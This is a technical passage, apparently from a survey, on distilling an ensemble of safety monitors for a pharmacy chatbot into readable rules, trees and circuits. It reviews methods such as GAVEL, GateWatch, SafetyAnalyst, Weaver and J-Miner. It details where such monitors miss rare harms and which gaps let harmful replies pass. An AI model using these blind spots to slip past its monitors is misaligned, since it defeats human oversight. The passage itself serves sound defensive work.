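Exact conversion works for forests because a forest has a finite list of thresholds on named features. The pharmacy's text classifier and guard model instead read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $10^{500}$ forms, too many for any algorithm to work through as it does a forest's cells. Even if one could, the resulting tree would test conditions such as "token 37 is *not*", which tell an auditor very little. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* describes exact faithfulness as typically out of reach for neural networks.

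The engineer could still use the method on part of the problem. He could describe each reply by a few readable yes/no features, train a forest on them to reproduce the ensemble's verdicts, and convert that forest exactly. The guarantee covers only the conversion, and the forest itself might miss some replies that the ensemble catches.

### Distilling a network that already contains a tree

A neural network can still be convertible if it has learned something simple. To say when, Boix-Adserà defines PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class of models can be distilled into a simpler class if an algorithm, given any model $f$ from the original class and random unlabelled inputs, returns a simpler model $g$ such that

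$$\Pr\Bigl[\,\Pr_{x \sim D}[g(x) \ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon\,\Bigr] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is the chance that the algorithm fails. The definition follows PAC-learning, a standard definition of learning from examples, except that a distiller gets the model itself, including its weights, as well as labeled examples.

To be sure of losing no more than 17 of the ensemble's 170 daily catches, the engineer needs at most 17 disagreements in 100,000 replies, so $\varepsilon$ must be 0.017%. Boix-Adserà proves that if a perfect student exists for every teacher in the class, a number of inputs proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ is enough. With $\delta$ at 5%, that is about 18,000 replies, up to a constant factor. The result doesn't account for computing time, and it doesn't apply when the best readable student is imperfect,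 which is more likely for a monitor. Finding the best student can then take many more inputs, and for some classes of models no finite number is enough.

His result on decision trees deals with computing time. Suppose a network reads $d$ yes/no inputs and gives the same verdicts as a small tree that nobody has written down. If the engineer can only submit inputs and read verdicts, recovering the tree is NP-hard. Boix-Adserà's algorithm avoids this obstacle by also reading the network's activations. It assumes that every partial path through the hidden tree, such as "M and not P", shows up in the activations as a simple weighted sum:

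$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x, \qquad \lVert w_S \rVert \le \tau.$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the vector of activations, $S$ is the set of conditions on the path, and $\tau$ limits the size of the weights.

The algorithm begins with single conditions and trains a small linear probe for each to check whether the activations contain it. It keeps the conditions that pass, extends each by one more condition and tests the resulting combinations the same way. The list stays manageable because activations can encode only a limited number of such combinations with small weights. Dynamic programming then assembles the best tree from the remaining combinations. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For other distributions it also grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the depth of the tree, so the method suits shallow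 trees.

Boix-Adserà tried the algorithm on networks he had trained to imitate random trees over 100 yes/no inputs. For trees of depth five, when the algorithm kept the 1,000 best combinations at each step, four of the five recovered trees agreed with the originals on all inputs, and the fifth agreed on 97%. The algorithm tested only about 0.02% of the possible combinations. When it kept just 10 at each step, agreement fell to between 69% and 81%.

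These networks were built to contain a tree, and there is little reason to expect one inside a guard model. The inputs would also have to be readable features, but a guard model takes tokens. If a member is a hosted service, the engineer can't read its activations. Even if each member contained a small tree, a single tree for their majority vote might be large. For example, the majority vote of nine one-question trees can require a tree with 252 leaves.

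### Extracting a few rules by integer programming

An engineer who can live with some disagreement can fix the length of the rule in advance and look for the best rule of that length. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, do this for forests. Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a candidate rule, so 500 trees of depth two supply up to 2,000 candidates. For each candidate $j$, the method computes a loss $\xi_j$, the number of training examples that the rule gets wrong, and a stability score $\phi_j$, which is higher if the rule's conditions recur throughout the forest. It then sets $z_j$ to 1 for the rules it keeps and to 0 for the others so as to maximise

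$$\lambda \sum_j \phi_j z_j - (1-\lambda) \sum_j \xi_j z_j.$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. The method keeps at most $\ell$ rules, and exactly one must cover each training example. Choosing whole-number values under constraints like these is called integer programming. Requiring exactly one rule per example makes the result easy to read, because an auditor never has to work out how rules interact.

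Bonasera and Carrizosa compared four methods of extracting rules from a forest of decision trees on 14 tabular datasets with two classes, allowing each method at most four rules. Their own method reached an average accuracy of 80%, the same as SIRUS, an older method that averages the predictions of frequently recurring rules. But it disagreed with the forest on 10.7% of cases, compared with 5.4% for SIRUS, even though its rules shared conditions with many more of the forest's trees. A form that adds up rules would plausibly imitate a vote better than one that picks a single rule, but this comparison isn't clean evidence for that, because NodeHarvest, which also weights its rules, disagreed on 17.9%.

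Some of the method's defaults would be dangerous in a monitor. When an output matches none of the rules, Bonasera and Carrizosa's method predicts the majority class. For the pharmacy that is "harmless", so an unfamiliar harmful reply would go out. When several rules match, the method uses the one that covers the most training data, which again favours letting the reply pass. The loss is also a problem at a low base rate, because four rules that all predict "harmless" would score almost perfectly. The engineer can fix this without changing the method, because the losses are computed beforehand and he can give missed harmful replies a larger loss. He would also have to count errors against the ensemble's verdicts, since the original loss uses the true labels. Bonasera and Carrizosa tested the method on tables and time series and left text to future work.

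Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, instead fix the depth of a single tree and let each test be a weighted sum of several features. Each test is then a small scorecard, so the model combines the strengths of trees and scorecards. It can express a nine-member majority vote in one test and "exactly one of two" in two tests, by checking whether at least one member flags and then whether both do. But an auditor has to read a set of weights at every step. To keep those sets short, Di Teodoro and colleagues penalise features that the forest rarely uses. In a monitor, that penalty could remove the one feature needed to detect a rare type of harm.

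## Choosing the inputs that the monitor reads

A short rule is readable only if its inputs are readable too. Anyone can follow "M AND E AND NOT P", but something has to decide whether a reply describes how to avoid the attention of staff (E). If the engineer uses the old guard model to decide this, the auditor can read the rule but can't see why the model judged E to be true or false.

There are five kinds of input to choose from. The table shows how each might detect E in the codeine reply.

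| Input | How it might detect E | What the auditor can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The reply contains "branches" and "notices" | Nothing |
| Extractors that a language model wrote | A short program counts the branches that the reply suggests visiting | Nothing, once the program exists |
| Concepts that a language model scores | The model answers "Does this reply describe how to avoid staff?" | How the model reaches its answer |
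| Named concepts in activations | A small network has learned to recognise evasion from examples | The network |
| Sparse autoencoder features | A feature with a description such as "concealment" fires | The weights behind the feature |

People can inspect words and extractors, but both depend on exact wording. The other inputs can respond to meaning, but only through models that nobody can interpret.

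### When different outputs look the same

Whatever the input, too few features can cause a collision, in which a harmful output becomes indistinguishable from a harmless one. Spanioli and David give the example of two prompts with opposite labels, which eight yes/no features describe as 01010011 and 01010000. With only the first four features, both become 0101, so no rule can classify both correctly.

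The engineer can calculate the damage before training anything. He groups his labelled outputs by their pattern of features and counts the harmless outputs $n_0(p)$ and harmful outputs $n_1(p)$ with each pattern $p$. The best possible rule gives each pattern its more common label, so over $N$ outputs

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \max\{n_0(p),\, n_1(p)\}.$$

Khalaf and colleagues' limit on combining rules has the same logic, with the members' verdicts in place of features.

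A collision directly reduces a monitor's coverage. Suppose the pharmacy drops E from its scorecard. The codeine reply now looks the same as a reply that explains how to collect a codeine prescription. If 40 of the ensemble's 170 daily catches share this pattern with 3,000 harmless replies, the monitor must flag all 3,040 or none of them. Flagging them would cause 3,000 false alarms, about three times the ensemble's 998. To match the ensemble's false positive rate, the monitor must therefore let the 40 harmful replies through, however it is trained.

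More features remove collisions but create another problem. Spanioli and David measured both effects on about 2,500 tweets, which they classified by whether the tweet expressed sadness:

| Features | Tweets that share a pattern with a tweet of the opposite label | Test patterns that also occurred in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.1% | Not reported |
| 16 | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| 32 | 7.7% | 13.3% |
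| 64 | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| 128 | 0.2% | 6.8% |

The 95.1% overstates how many errors a rule would have to make. If one sad tweet has the same pattern as 50 others, all 51 count as collisions, although the best rule would get only one wrong. The 0.2% is low because, with 128 features, nearly every tweet has its own pattern. A rule could therefore separate the known tweets almost perfectly and still fail on new ones.

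The engineer should count collisions separately for each type of harm, using examples outside the test set. If most fraud outputs have the same feature patterns as common harmless replies, he needs different features, because changing the form of the rule won't help.

### Words and small programs

The simplest input is a set of yes/no features, each recording whether the output contains a particular word. These features leave out numbers, punctuation and word order. "Ask the pharmacist before you take more" and "Take more before you ask the pharmacist" contain the same words, so the input is always the same for both.

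Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, get around this by having a language model write small programs that read the raw text. Their system, CLIPPER, builds a classifier one rule at a time. In each round it draws up to 100 labelled examples, and the language model writes one rule for them as a short Python function. CLIPPER then scores the rule on the whole training set. If $p$ is the total weight of the positive examples that the rule matches, $q$ the total weight of the negative ones and $\epsilon$ a small constant, an accepted rule gets the confidence

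$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}.$$

Positive examples that the rule matches then lose weight, and negative examples that it matches gain weight, so the next sample includes more of the examples the classifier still gets wrong. The finished classifier adds the confidences of all matching rules to a fixed starting value and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. It is a scorecard whose features are programs, and it runs without the language model.

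Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, an older rule learner that follows the same rounds but finds its rules by a conventional search over words. They used five text datasets, two on spam and three on the sentiment of reviews. With 750 training examples, the average errors were:

| Rule builder | Input | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional search | Words | 26.0% |
| Language model | Words | 16.4% |
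| Language model | Raw text | 14.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the language model's choice of words, and only 1.6 points came from reading the raw text. One dataset of YouTube comments, on which the conventional search had an error of 34.0%, accounts for part of the gap. The model may also have seen these old datasets in training. The raw text mattered more on economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training cutoff, where the error was 8.4% for the conventional search, 9.0% for the language model with words and 6.9% for the language model with raw text.

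These rules remain weak where people express the same thing in many ways. Using the raw text, CLIPPER still misclassified 24.8% of film reviews, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The codeine reply is similarly difficult because none of its words is dangerous by itself. Gao and colleagues' named variables are one attempt to capture more than the literal words.

Programs work best when the monitor needs a value. Kumar and colleagues had the language model write extractors for ten items in medical notes, such as sodium level and weight. The extractors' answers were right 96.1% of the time, and they found 91.4% of the values. The pharmacy could use an extractor to read how many packs of codeine a reply recommends and compare the number with the legal limit. People can also predict such a program's errors by reading it. For example, one of the rules returns "Female" whenever a note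 contains "woman", "female" or "girl", so it will misread a note about a man who lives with a woman.

CLIPPER is almost entirely transparent, except for why the language model proposed these rules rather than others. But it learned from true labels, not from an ensemble, and the only unwanted content in these tests was spam.

### Concepts that a language model scores

Language models can judge meaning directly, and *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses them to supply the inputs for a readable formula. The system screens each user prompt before the chatbot answers. A language model lists who would be affected if the chatbot complied, what might harm or benefit each of them, and what effects would follow. It also rates how likely, how large and how immediate each effect is. Li and colleagues call the result a harm-benefit tree.

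A formula then turns the tree into a harmfulness score. For each effect $e$ that an action $a$ has on a stakeholder $s$, it multiplies a weight $c_a$ for the category of action by weights for how likely ($l_e$), how large ($x_e$) and how immediate ($t_e$) the effect is, and by a discount $\gamma$. The score is the sum of these products:

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_{s,\,a,\,e} \gamma\, c_a\, l_e\, x_e\, t_e.$$

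The formula has 28 adjustable weights. Sixteen are for categories of harmful action, such as privacy violations, and ten are for the likelihood and extent of effects. The other two, written as $\gamma$, discount benefits and delayed effects. Li and colleagues fitted all 28 to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. An auditor could, for example, question why defamation has the largest weight of any category, above child harm and self-harm, or why a benefit counts only 7.59% as much as a harm. An operator who disagrees with either number can change it without retraining a model.

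SafetyAnalyst uses distillation only to produce the inputs. Five large language models generated 18.5 million features for about 19,000 prompts, and two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each learned to generate the trees, one for harms and one for benefits. On 300 held-out prompts, the formula reached an F1 score of 88.8% with the small models' trees, compared with 87.7 to 91.8% with trees from three of the teachers, so distilling the features lost little performance. Because the teachers never voted on a verdict, this result does not show how much of an ensemble's coverage would survive distillation.

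Across several public benchmarks, SafetyAnalyst's readable formula had an average F1 score of 81.2%. The best specialised guard, the opaque WildGuard, had 71.7%, and GPT-4 had 81.6%. Nearly all of SafetyAnalyst's lead of almost 10 points over WildGuard comes from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts that makes up 55% of the test material. SafetyAnalyst scored 75.4% there and WildGuard 58.2%. WildGuard did better on WildGuardTest, the only benchmark that Li and colleagues describe as including harmless prompts. It scored 91.7% against SafetyAnalyst's 90.9% on ordinary prompts, and 85.5% against 79.6% on adversarial ones. WildGuard may have had an advantage on this test, since the same team created both. Still, these results don't show that SafetyAnalyst catches more at the same false positive rate.

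An auditor can read the 28 weights but can't find out why the two Llama models listed one harm and omitted another. If a harm is missing from the tree, changing the weights can't add it. Li and colleagues had 126 people rate the generated features, and most found them plausible, but this doesn't test for omissions. The trees are also long (the teachers produced nearly 1,000 features per prompt), and because the score is a sum, it depends on how many effects the model happens to list.

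SafetyAnalyst also needs a lot of compute. It took 6.12 seconds per prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard. For the pharmacy's 100,000 daily replies, that would be 170 hours of processor time a day instead of 6. A few direct questions, such as whether a reply describes how to avoid staff, would be faster and easier to audit, but the engineer would have to know in advance which questions to ask.

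### Named concepts in activations

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) uses Boolean rules over 23 concepts that a detector finds in a chatbot's activations. The concepts include threatening someone, discussing taxation and telling the user to click on something. The rule for scams that impersonate the tax authority is "threatens AND discusses taxation".

To build the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected about 300 short texts for each concept. They told the chatbot's language model to think about the concept while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small neural network on these activations to estimate, for every token, the probability that each concept was present. In use, a concept counts as present once its probability passes a threshold anywhere in the conversation.

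Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine types of misuse, using generated conversations, including harmless ones on closely related topics. Its balanced accuracy averaged 96%, and its false positive rate was between 0 and 2% for each type. A network that learned to recognise the nine types directly from activations had a balanced accuracy of 92% and a false positive rate of 7%. Using named concepts therefore improved the results. Rozenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant patterns that a network also learns when it is trained on broad examples of misuse.

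The false positive rate was higher in other tests. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. At 8.8%, the pharmacy would have about 8,800 false alarms a day. In a separate comparison of ways to read activations, the chosen method had a false positive rate of 14% for e-commerce scams.

Activations depend less on wording than text does. When Rozenfeld and colleagues padded harmful conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4, judging the text alone, detected only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions. GAVEL, which reads activations, detected more than 85% of every type of harmful conversation. Although GAVEL had learned from English texts, it also caught between 86% and 98% of the harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, on the four types tested.

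The rules are short enough for a reader to find their faults. The election-propaganda rule flags any conversation in which the chatbot creates content and electoral politics comes up. Taken literally, it would flag a neutral guide to voter registration. Once a concept appears, it counts as present for the rest of the conversation, so a threat in a short story and a later question about tax could together trigger the tax-scam rule.

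An auditor still can't see how the network that detects the concepts makes its decisions, though they can test it on new sentences. Rozenfeld and colleagues labeled one set of texts "threatens", but the network may respond to something else those texts have in common. People also wrote GAVEL's rules with particular misuses in mind, and GAVEL didn't learn from an ensemble.

### Sparse autoencoder features

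A sparse autoencoder removes the need to choose concepts beforehand. It learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Software then describes each feature based on the texts that activate it, though these descriptions may be unreliable.

GateWatch, Spanioli and David's system, builds small Boolean circuits from such features. It first turns each feature into three yes/no values: whether it fires at the last token, whether it fires anywhere in the text, and whether it fires at least twice. They tested it on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers with about 16,000 features each, or roughly two million yes/no values in total.

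To choose among them, GateWatch ranks each value $b_j$ by its firing asymmetry, the difference between how often it is true for positive examples ($y=1$) and for negative ones ($y=0$):

$$r_j = \bigl|\Pr(b_j=1 \mid y=1) - \Pr(b_j=1 \mid y=0)\bigr|.$$

Only the highest-ranked values go on to the next step, which can exclude features that detect rare harms. In the earlier example, fraud accounted for 20 of the 100 harmful outputs. A feature that fires on every fraud output and on nothing harmless would have an asymmetry of 0.20. A vague feature that fires on 60% of harmful outputs and 30% of harmless ones would have an asymmetry of 0.30 and rank higher. The engineer could avoid this by ranking features separately for each type of harm. Ranking features one at a time can also miss useful combinations, as Spanioli and David acknowledge. If an output is harmful when exactly one of two features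 fires, both features can have an asymmetry of zero.

GateWatch then builds circuits in three ways and keeps the one that does best on validation examples:

- **Search** tries out formulas made of AND, OR, XOR and NOT.
- **Train** starts with a network in which each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible functions of two yes/no inputs. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight.
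- **Compile** converts a trained classifier into gates and then prunes them.

Compile starts by fitting a weighted sum of the selected features, rounding the weights to whole numbers, and using chip-design software to convert the resulting scorecard into a circuit. These circuits are far too large to read, averaging 6,157 gates when they used only the last token at layer 20.

To prune a circuit $C$, Compile tests what happens if it replaces the output of a gate $g$ with 0, with 1 or with either of the gate's two inputs. The gate's importance is the accuracy lost with the best of these replacements:

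$$I(g) = \mathrm{Acc}(C) - \max_{r}\,\mathrm{Acc}(C_{g\leftarrow r}).$$

Compile replaces the least important gates, has the chip-design software simplify the result, and repeats until the circuit is small enough or stops shrinking. A single replacement can remove several gates. In Spanioli and David's illustration, fixing one gate at 1 made another gate always output 0, and the seven-gate circuit shrank to "$b_1$ OR $b_2$".

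Pruning can reduce accuracy, though. With only the last token at layer 20, the full circuits had an average accuracy of 79.17%, and the versions that Compile cut to five gates or fewer averaged 70.95%. Pruning by accuracy can also remove gates that catch rare harms. Each task had just 100 validation examples, so a gate that catches one unusual harmful output and wrongly flags one harmless output has a measured importance of zero.

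Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 classification tasks, including spam, toxicity and sentiment. Search gave the best results on average, with circuits of 3.5 gates and 3.8 features:

| Classifier | What it reads | Average accuracy | Readable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best opaque probe | Last token, layer 20 | 83.84% | No |
| Probe on 16,384 features | Last token, layer 20 | 81.66% | No |
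| Circuit with up to five gates | All tokens, all 42 layers | 80.49% | Yes |
| Circuit with up to five gates | Last token, layer 20 | 74.02% | Yes |

The small circuit came within 1.17 points of the probe with 16,384 features, but the circuit could draw on far more of the model. When both read the same layer and token, the circuit was 7.64 points behind. The first comparison therefore doesn't show that four features hold nearly as much information as 16,384, but it is still useful to an engineer, who can read every layer.

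The choice of inputs mattered more here than the form of the rule. Spanioli and David gave the features from the Search circuits to four other kinds of classifier, including a neural network, and these scored between 80.39% and 80.61%. The circuits were already using almost all the useful information in those features.

How useful the features were depended on the task. On 13 tasks about the content of a text, such as detecting spam, the circuits beat the 16,384-feature probe by an average of 2.57 points. On 11 tasks about relations, such as whether two questions mean the same thing, they were 5.58 points behind. One of the wins means little, because the circuit scored 98.84% at recognising AI-generated text on a test set where always guessing the more common label would score 98.8%. The weakness on relations matters when monitoring a chatbot, because a reply is often harmful only in light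 of the question. For example, "Yes, that's a safe dose" contains no harmful concept, but it is dangerous if the dose in the question is unsafe.

GateWatch's rule is fully readable, but each feature still depends on thousands of learned weights, and some features' descriptions have no obvious connection to the task. For example, one circuit tests whether a passage answers a question, but its inputs include features for intellectual property and crisis terminology.

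Spanioli and David trained the circuits on labelled benchmark texts, without an ensemble as teacher, and did not test the circuits' accuracy in live monitoring. An engineer could train them on an ensemble's verdicts instead, but the ranking and pruning would increase the risk of missing cases that only one member catches.

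## Training the monitor on the ensemble's verdicts

Once the form and inputs are settled, the engineer collects a transfer set, records the ensemble's scores on it, turns the scores into targets, fits the student, freezes it, and tests it on outputs not used in training. Fitting a short rule is usually quick, but the choices he makes before fitting probably have more effect on whether the student still catches the rare cases the ensemble caught.

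### Collecting the transfer set

The simplest transfer set is a random sample of logged replies. It has the same mix as the traffic the monitor will process, so the student isn't trained on skewed proportions. But a sample of 50,000 contains only about 11 replies that C, the fraud classifier in the earlier example, catches and the other monitors miss.

The engineer can find more unique catches without labeling anything by looking for disagreements between members. In that example, C alone flags 22 harmful and 499 harmless replies a day. Ten days of C's lone flags give him 5,210 replies, including about 220 unique catches, twenty times as many as in the random sample. But the other 4,990 are false alarms, and a teacher that flags whenever any member flags would train the student to flag those too. A reviewer who spends a minute on each reply could sort all 5,210 in about 87 hours. This is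 probably the best use of a limited budget for human labels, because the ensemble's verdict is least reliable where its members disagree.

Some harms are too rare even for this, and the engineer has to take examples from past incidents, deliberate attacks or replies written by a language model. Such examples can share accidental features. If every fraud reply the language model writes is longer than a real one, the student may learn to flag long replies. Adding a harmless reply from the same source for each harmful one makes length useless as a clue.

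These additions make the transfer set unrepresentative of real traffic. If half the set is harmful but only 0.2% of real replies are, the student will flag far too many replies. The engineer could weight each reply by the inverse of its chance of selection, but the rare harms would then have as little influence on training as they had before the additions. It is better to train the student on the enriched set and choose its threshold on a random sample of real replies, which sets the false positive rate for real traffic.

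### New outputs for a growing tree

As a decision tree grows, each leaf has fewer examples to learn from. If every question halves a set of 50,000 replies, a leaf below ten questions has about 49 replies, too few to choose the next question reliably. Bastani and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by generating new data for each split. Their algorithm first fits a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs. Before splitting a leaf, it draws new inputs from this mixture that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, has the teacher label them, and picks the split that best separates the labels.

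Bastani and colleagues truncated the distributions they sampled from at the limits set by the path to a leaf, so every input they drew reached that leaf and was usable. TREPAN used a similar principle in the 1990s. Breiman and Shang's born-again trees instead discarded artificial inputs that didn't reach the right leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, that method needs about a million draws to get 1,000 usable inputs.

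With random forests as teachers, Bastani and colleagues extracted trees that matched the forest better than trees from CART, a standard tree learner. The gain was largest on the smallest dataset, 97 prostate cancer patients, where the F1 score for agreement with the forest was 0.900, compared with 0.818 for CART. On 569 breast cancer cases, the scores were 0.957 and 0.945. Their trees were also more stable than born-again trees. When they extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 20,000 samples per estimate, an average of 67% of corresponding nodes were identical between two trees, compared with 25% for the born-again trees. This stability means an auditor doesn't have to study an unrelated tree after every retraining.

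The method doesn't transfer directly to text. A forest can classify an invented list of feature values, but the monitors in the pharmacy's ensemble need an actual reply to classify. The engineer could ask a language model to write replies that fit a path, such as "discusses a controlled medicine, doesn't mention a pharmacist", and run the ensemble on them. He would then have to check that these replies resemble the chatbot's. More recent systems for text, such as CLIPPER and the one in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, concentrate on the student's mistakes instead.

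### Hard verdicts or graded scores

The engineer should run every member on every output in the transfer set and store all the scores, so that he can later try another combining rule without running the members again. He should also record each member's version, since an update to a hosted guard model could change its scores partway through scoring.

He then decides what the student should learn to predict. A hard verdict is simply "flag" or "pass". The codeine reply scored 0.12, 0.81 and 0.44, so under the two-out-of-three rule its hard verdict is "pass", the same as for a reply about opening hours. A graded target, such as the average of 0.46, shows that the reply was a close call. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a scorecard's weights, can use a graded target $q$ directly. If the student predicts the probability $p$, its loss is

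$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$.

Hard verdicts suit trees and rule lists, which output verdicts themselves. They also avoid the problem of members scoring on different scales, where 0.8 may mean near certainty from one member and mild suspicion from another. Graded targets carry more information per reply, but only if the members' scores are combined in a meaningful way. A plain average treats every member as equally reliable and dilutes a warning that only one member gives.

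### How Weaver combines many scores into one

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest case to distilling an ensemble of monitors. Its system, Weaver, combines up to 33 verifiers, which are models that score whether an answer is correct. A language model writes 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picks the one it rates most likely to be right.

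With plenty of labelled answers, weighting the verifiers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. The accuracy of the weighted ensembles dropped by 20.1% on average when only 1% of the data was labelled. Weaver therefore uses weak supervision, which estimates each verifier's reliability mainly from how often the verifiers agree with each other.

Weaver first rescales the scores, turns each into a yes or no vote, and drops verifiers that nearly always vote the same way. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are correct, $r_i$ the share of correct answers that verifier $i$ accepts, and $f_i$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the verifiers' errors are independent once the truth is known, then

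$$\Pr(i \text{ accepts})=\pi r_i+(1-\pi)f_i,$$

$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ accept})=\pi r_i r_j+(1-\pi)f_i f_j.$$

Weaver can count the left-hand sides without labels, and it estimates $\pi$ from five to ten labelled questions. Together, the two equations give the covariance of two verifiers' votes, which is how far their joint acceptances exceed what chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(i,j)=\pi(1-\pi)(r_i-f_i)(r_j-f_j).$$

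Three verifiers have three such covariances, enough to solve for all three differences $r_i-f_i$ if most of the verifiers do better than chance. With more verifiers, Weaver looks for the values that fit all pairs best. Bayes' rule then turns any pattern of votes $s_1,\dots,s_m$ into one probability:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid s)=\frac{\pi\prod_i \Pr(s_i\mid \text{correct})}{\pi\prod_i \Pr(s_i\mid \text{correct})+(1-\pi)\prod_i \Pr(s_i\mid \text{wrong})}.$$

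Taking logarithms turns the products in Weaver's combining rule into sums, so each verifier's vote adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. The rule is therefore a scorecard, although the verifiers themselves are opaque.

### What weak supervision would do to a specialist

Assuming independent errors is dangerous when an ensemble includes a specialist. Suppose we add 100 harmless outputs to the 100 harmful ones from the earlier example, and each member wrongly flags a different one of the harmless outputs. A and B both flag 74 of the 200 outputs, while C shares only 12 flags with each of them. Solving the equations with harm in place of correctness gives C a recall of about 15% and a false positive rate of about 11%, but the true values are 25% and 1%.

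C looks unreliable because it disagrees with two members that mostly duplicate each other. With natural logarithms, a flag from C should add 3.2 points to the evidence of harm, but under these estimates it would add 0.3. The same equations give B a negative false positive rate, which is impossible and a sign that the assumption has failed.

Weaver would discard C before this calculation. When between 20% and 80% of a dataset is positive, Weaver drops any verifier that votes yes on less than 20% or more than 80% of it, and C flags only 13%. Dropping such verifiers raised Saad-Falcon and colleagues' average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. It helped because all their verifiers were judging the same thing, but a fraud classifier that rarely flags may be working correctly. The engineer could estimate weights separately for each type of harm, or exempt C from the weighting with a rule such as "C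 flags, or A and B both flag".

### How well a small model learned Weaver's scores

Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the question and answer alone, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. They report two figures for how much of Weaver's accuracy it kept, 98.7% and 98.2%, and their detailed results imply 97.8%.

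These percentages are flattering because even the first of the 100 answers was correct 68.4% of the time. The full ensemble raised that to 87.9%, and the student reached 86.0%, so the student kept about 90% of the improvement. By the same measure, Domingos's rule set kept 60% and the speech network more than 80%. The student needed a lot of data to get there:

| Share of data used for training | Student's average accuracy | Approximate share of the improvement kept |
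|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 71.3% | 15% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 35% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 67% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 90% |

The student was still improving when the data ran out. The teacher's quality also mattered. Students trained on the verdicts of an unweighted ensemble reached 82.5% with the same 80% of the data.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a compute saving of 99.97%, which doesn't match the figures they give. They list 35.35 exaFLOPs per question for the full ensemble and 1.01 for the student (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), which implies a saving of about 97%. That is close to the 97.3% they report for generation and verification together, so the 1.01 probably includes writing the 100 answers. They also report that the student adds only 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers, which would put the student's own share at about 0.006 exaFLOPs. In that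 case, 99.97% is roughly right for verification alone. That is the relevant figure for the pharmacy, whose chatbot has to write its replies anyway.

Weaver's student is opaque, and it scores answers for correctness rather than harmfulness. Its task also tolerates more errors than a monitor's. If 40 of the 100 answers are correct, the student can underrate 39 of them and still succeed by ranking the remaining one first. A monitor that let 39 of 40 harmful replies through would be useless. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much recall an ensemble of monitors would keep after distillation.

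### Fitting a readable rule with J-Miner

J-Miner, by Gao and colleagues, is the closest example of a readable student, though its teacher is a single classifier rather than an ensemble. For each of six yes/no tasks, they fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter language model, then looked for a short rule that gives the same verdicts.

The rule's inputs come from the classifier's activations. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into scores for the words in its vocabulary. J-Miner uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to do the same for earlier layers. At each token, it records the three highest-scoring words in each of ten layers, then pools them into one set for the whole text. Each word in the vocabulary becomes a yes/no variable that is true if the word is in that set. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was true because of the words "dark" and "shameless".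 On average, only 9.8% of the true variables were words that appeared in the text. J-Miner excludes label words such as "toxic", so the rule can't simply copy the classifier's answer from its activations.

J-Miner ranks the variables by firing asymmetry, as GateWatch does, but uses the classifier's verdicts in place of true labels. A rule with one yes/no variable can only follow it, reverse it, or ignore it and always give the same answer. If the variable's asymmetry is $\Delta$, the best of these rules has a balanced fidelity of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Delta$, which is the share of cases where it agrees with the classifier, counting both verdicts equally. For example, a variable that is true for 80% of the texts the classifier marks positive and 20% of those it marks negative has $\Delta = 0.6$ and gives a balanced fidelity of 80%.

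Before ranking, J-Miner drops every variable that is true in less than 3% of the texts. That is reasonable for balanced data, but fraud makes up only 0.04% of replies in the pharmacy's raw logs, so even a variable that detected fraud perfectly would be dropped. The engineer would need a transfer set with a higher share of fraud or a separate cutoff for each type of harm.

J-Miner then fits two kinds of rule to the top 16 variables. One is a scorecard, fitted by logistic regression to the classifier's hard verdicts. The other is a Boolean formula with at most five variables, which J-Miner finds by searching combinations of AND, OR and NOT for the one with the highest fidelity. The logistic regression gives both verdicts the same total weight, so if a teacher flags 600 of 50,000 replies, one missed flag counts as much as 82 false alarms. Common harms can still outweigh rare ones. If 11 of the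 600 flags are C's unique catches, they get less than 2% of the weight on flagged replies unless the engineer raises it.

### How closely J-Miner's rules matched the classifier

One variable was enough to reproduce 76.7% of the classifier's verdicts on average, and 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted scorecards to 16 literal words from the text:

| Task | 16 literal words | Boolean rule, up to 5 variables | Scorecard, 16 variables |
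|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
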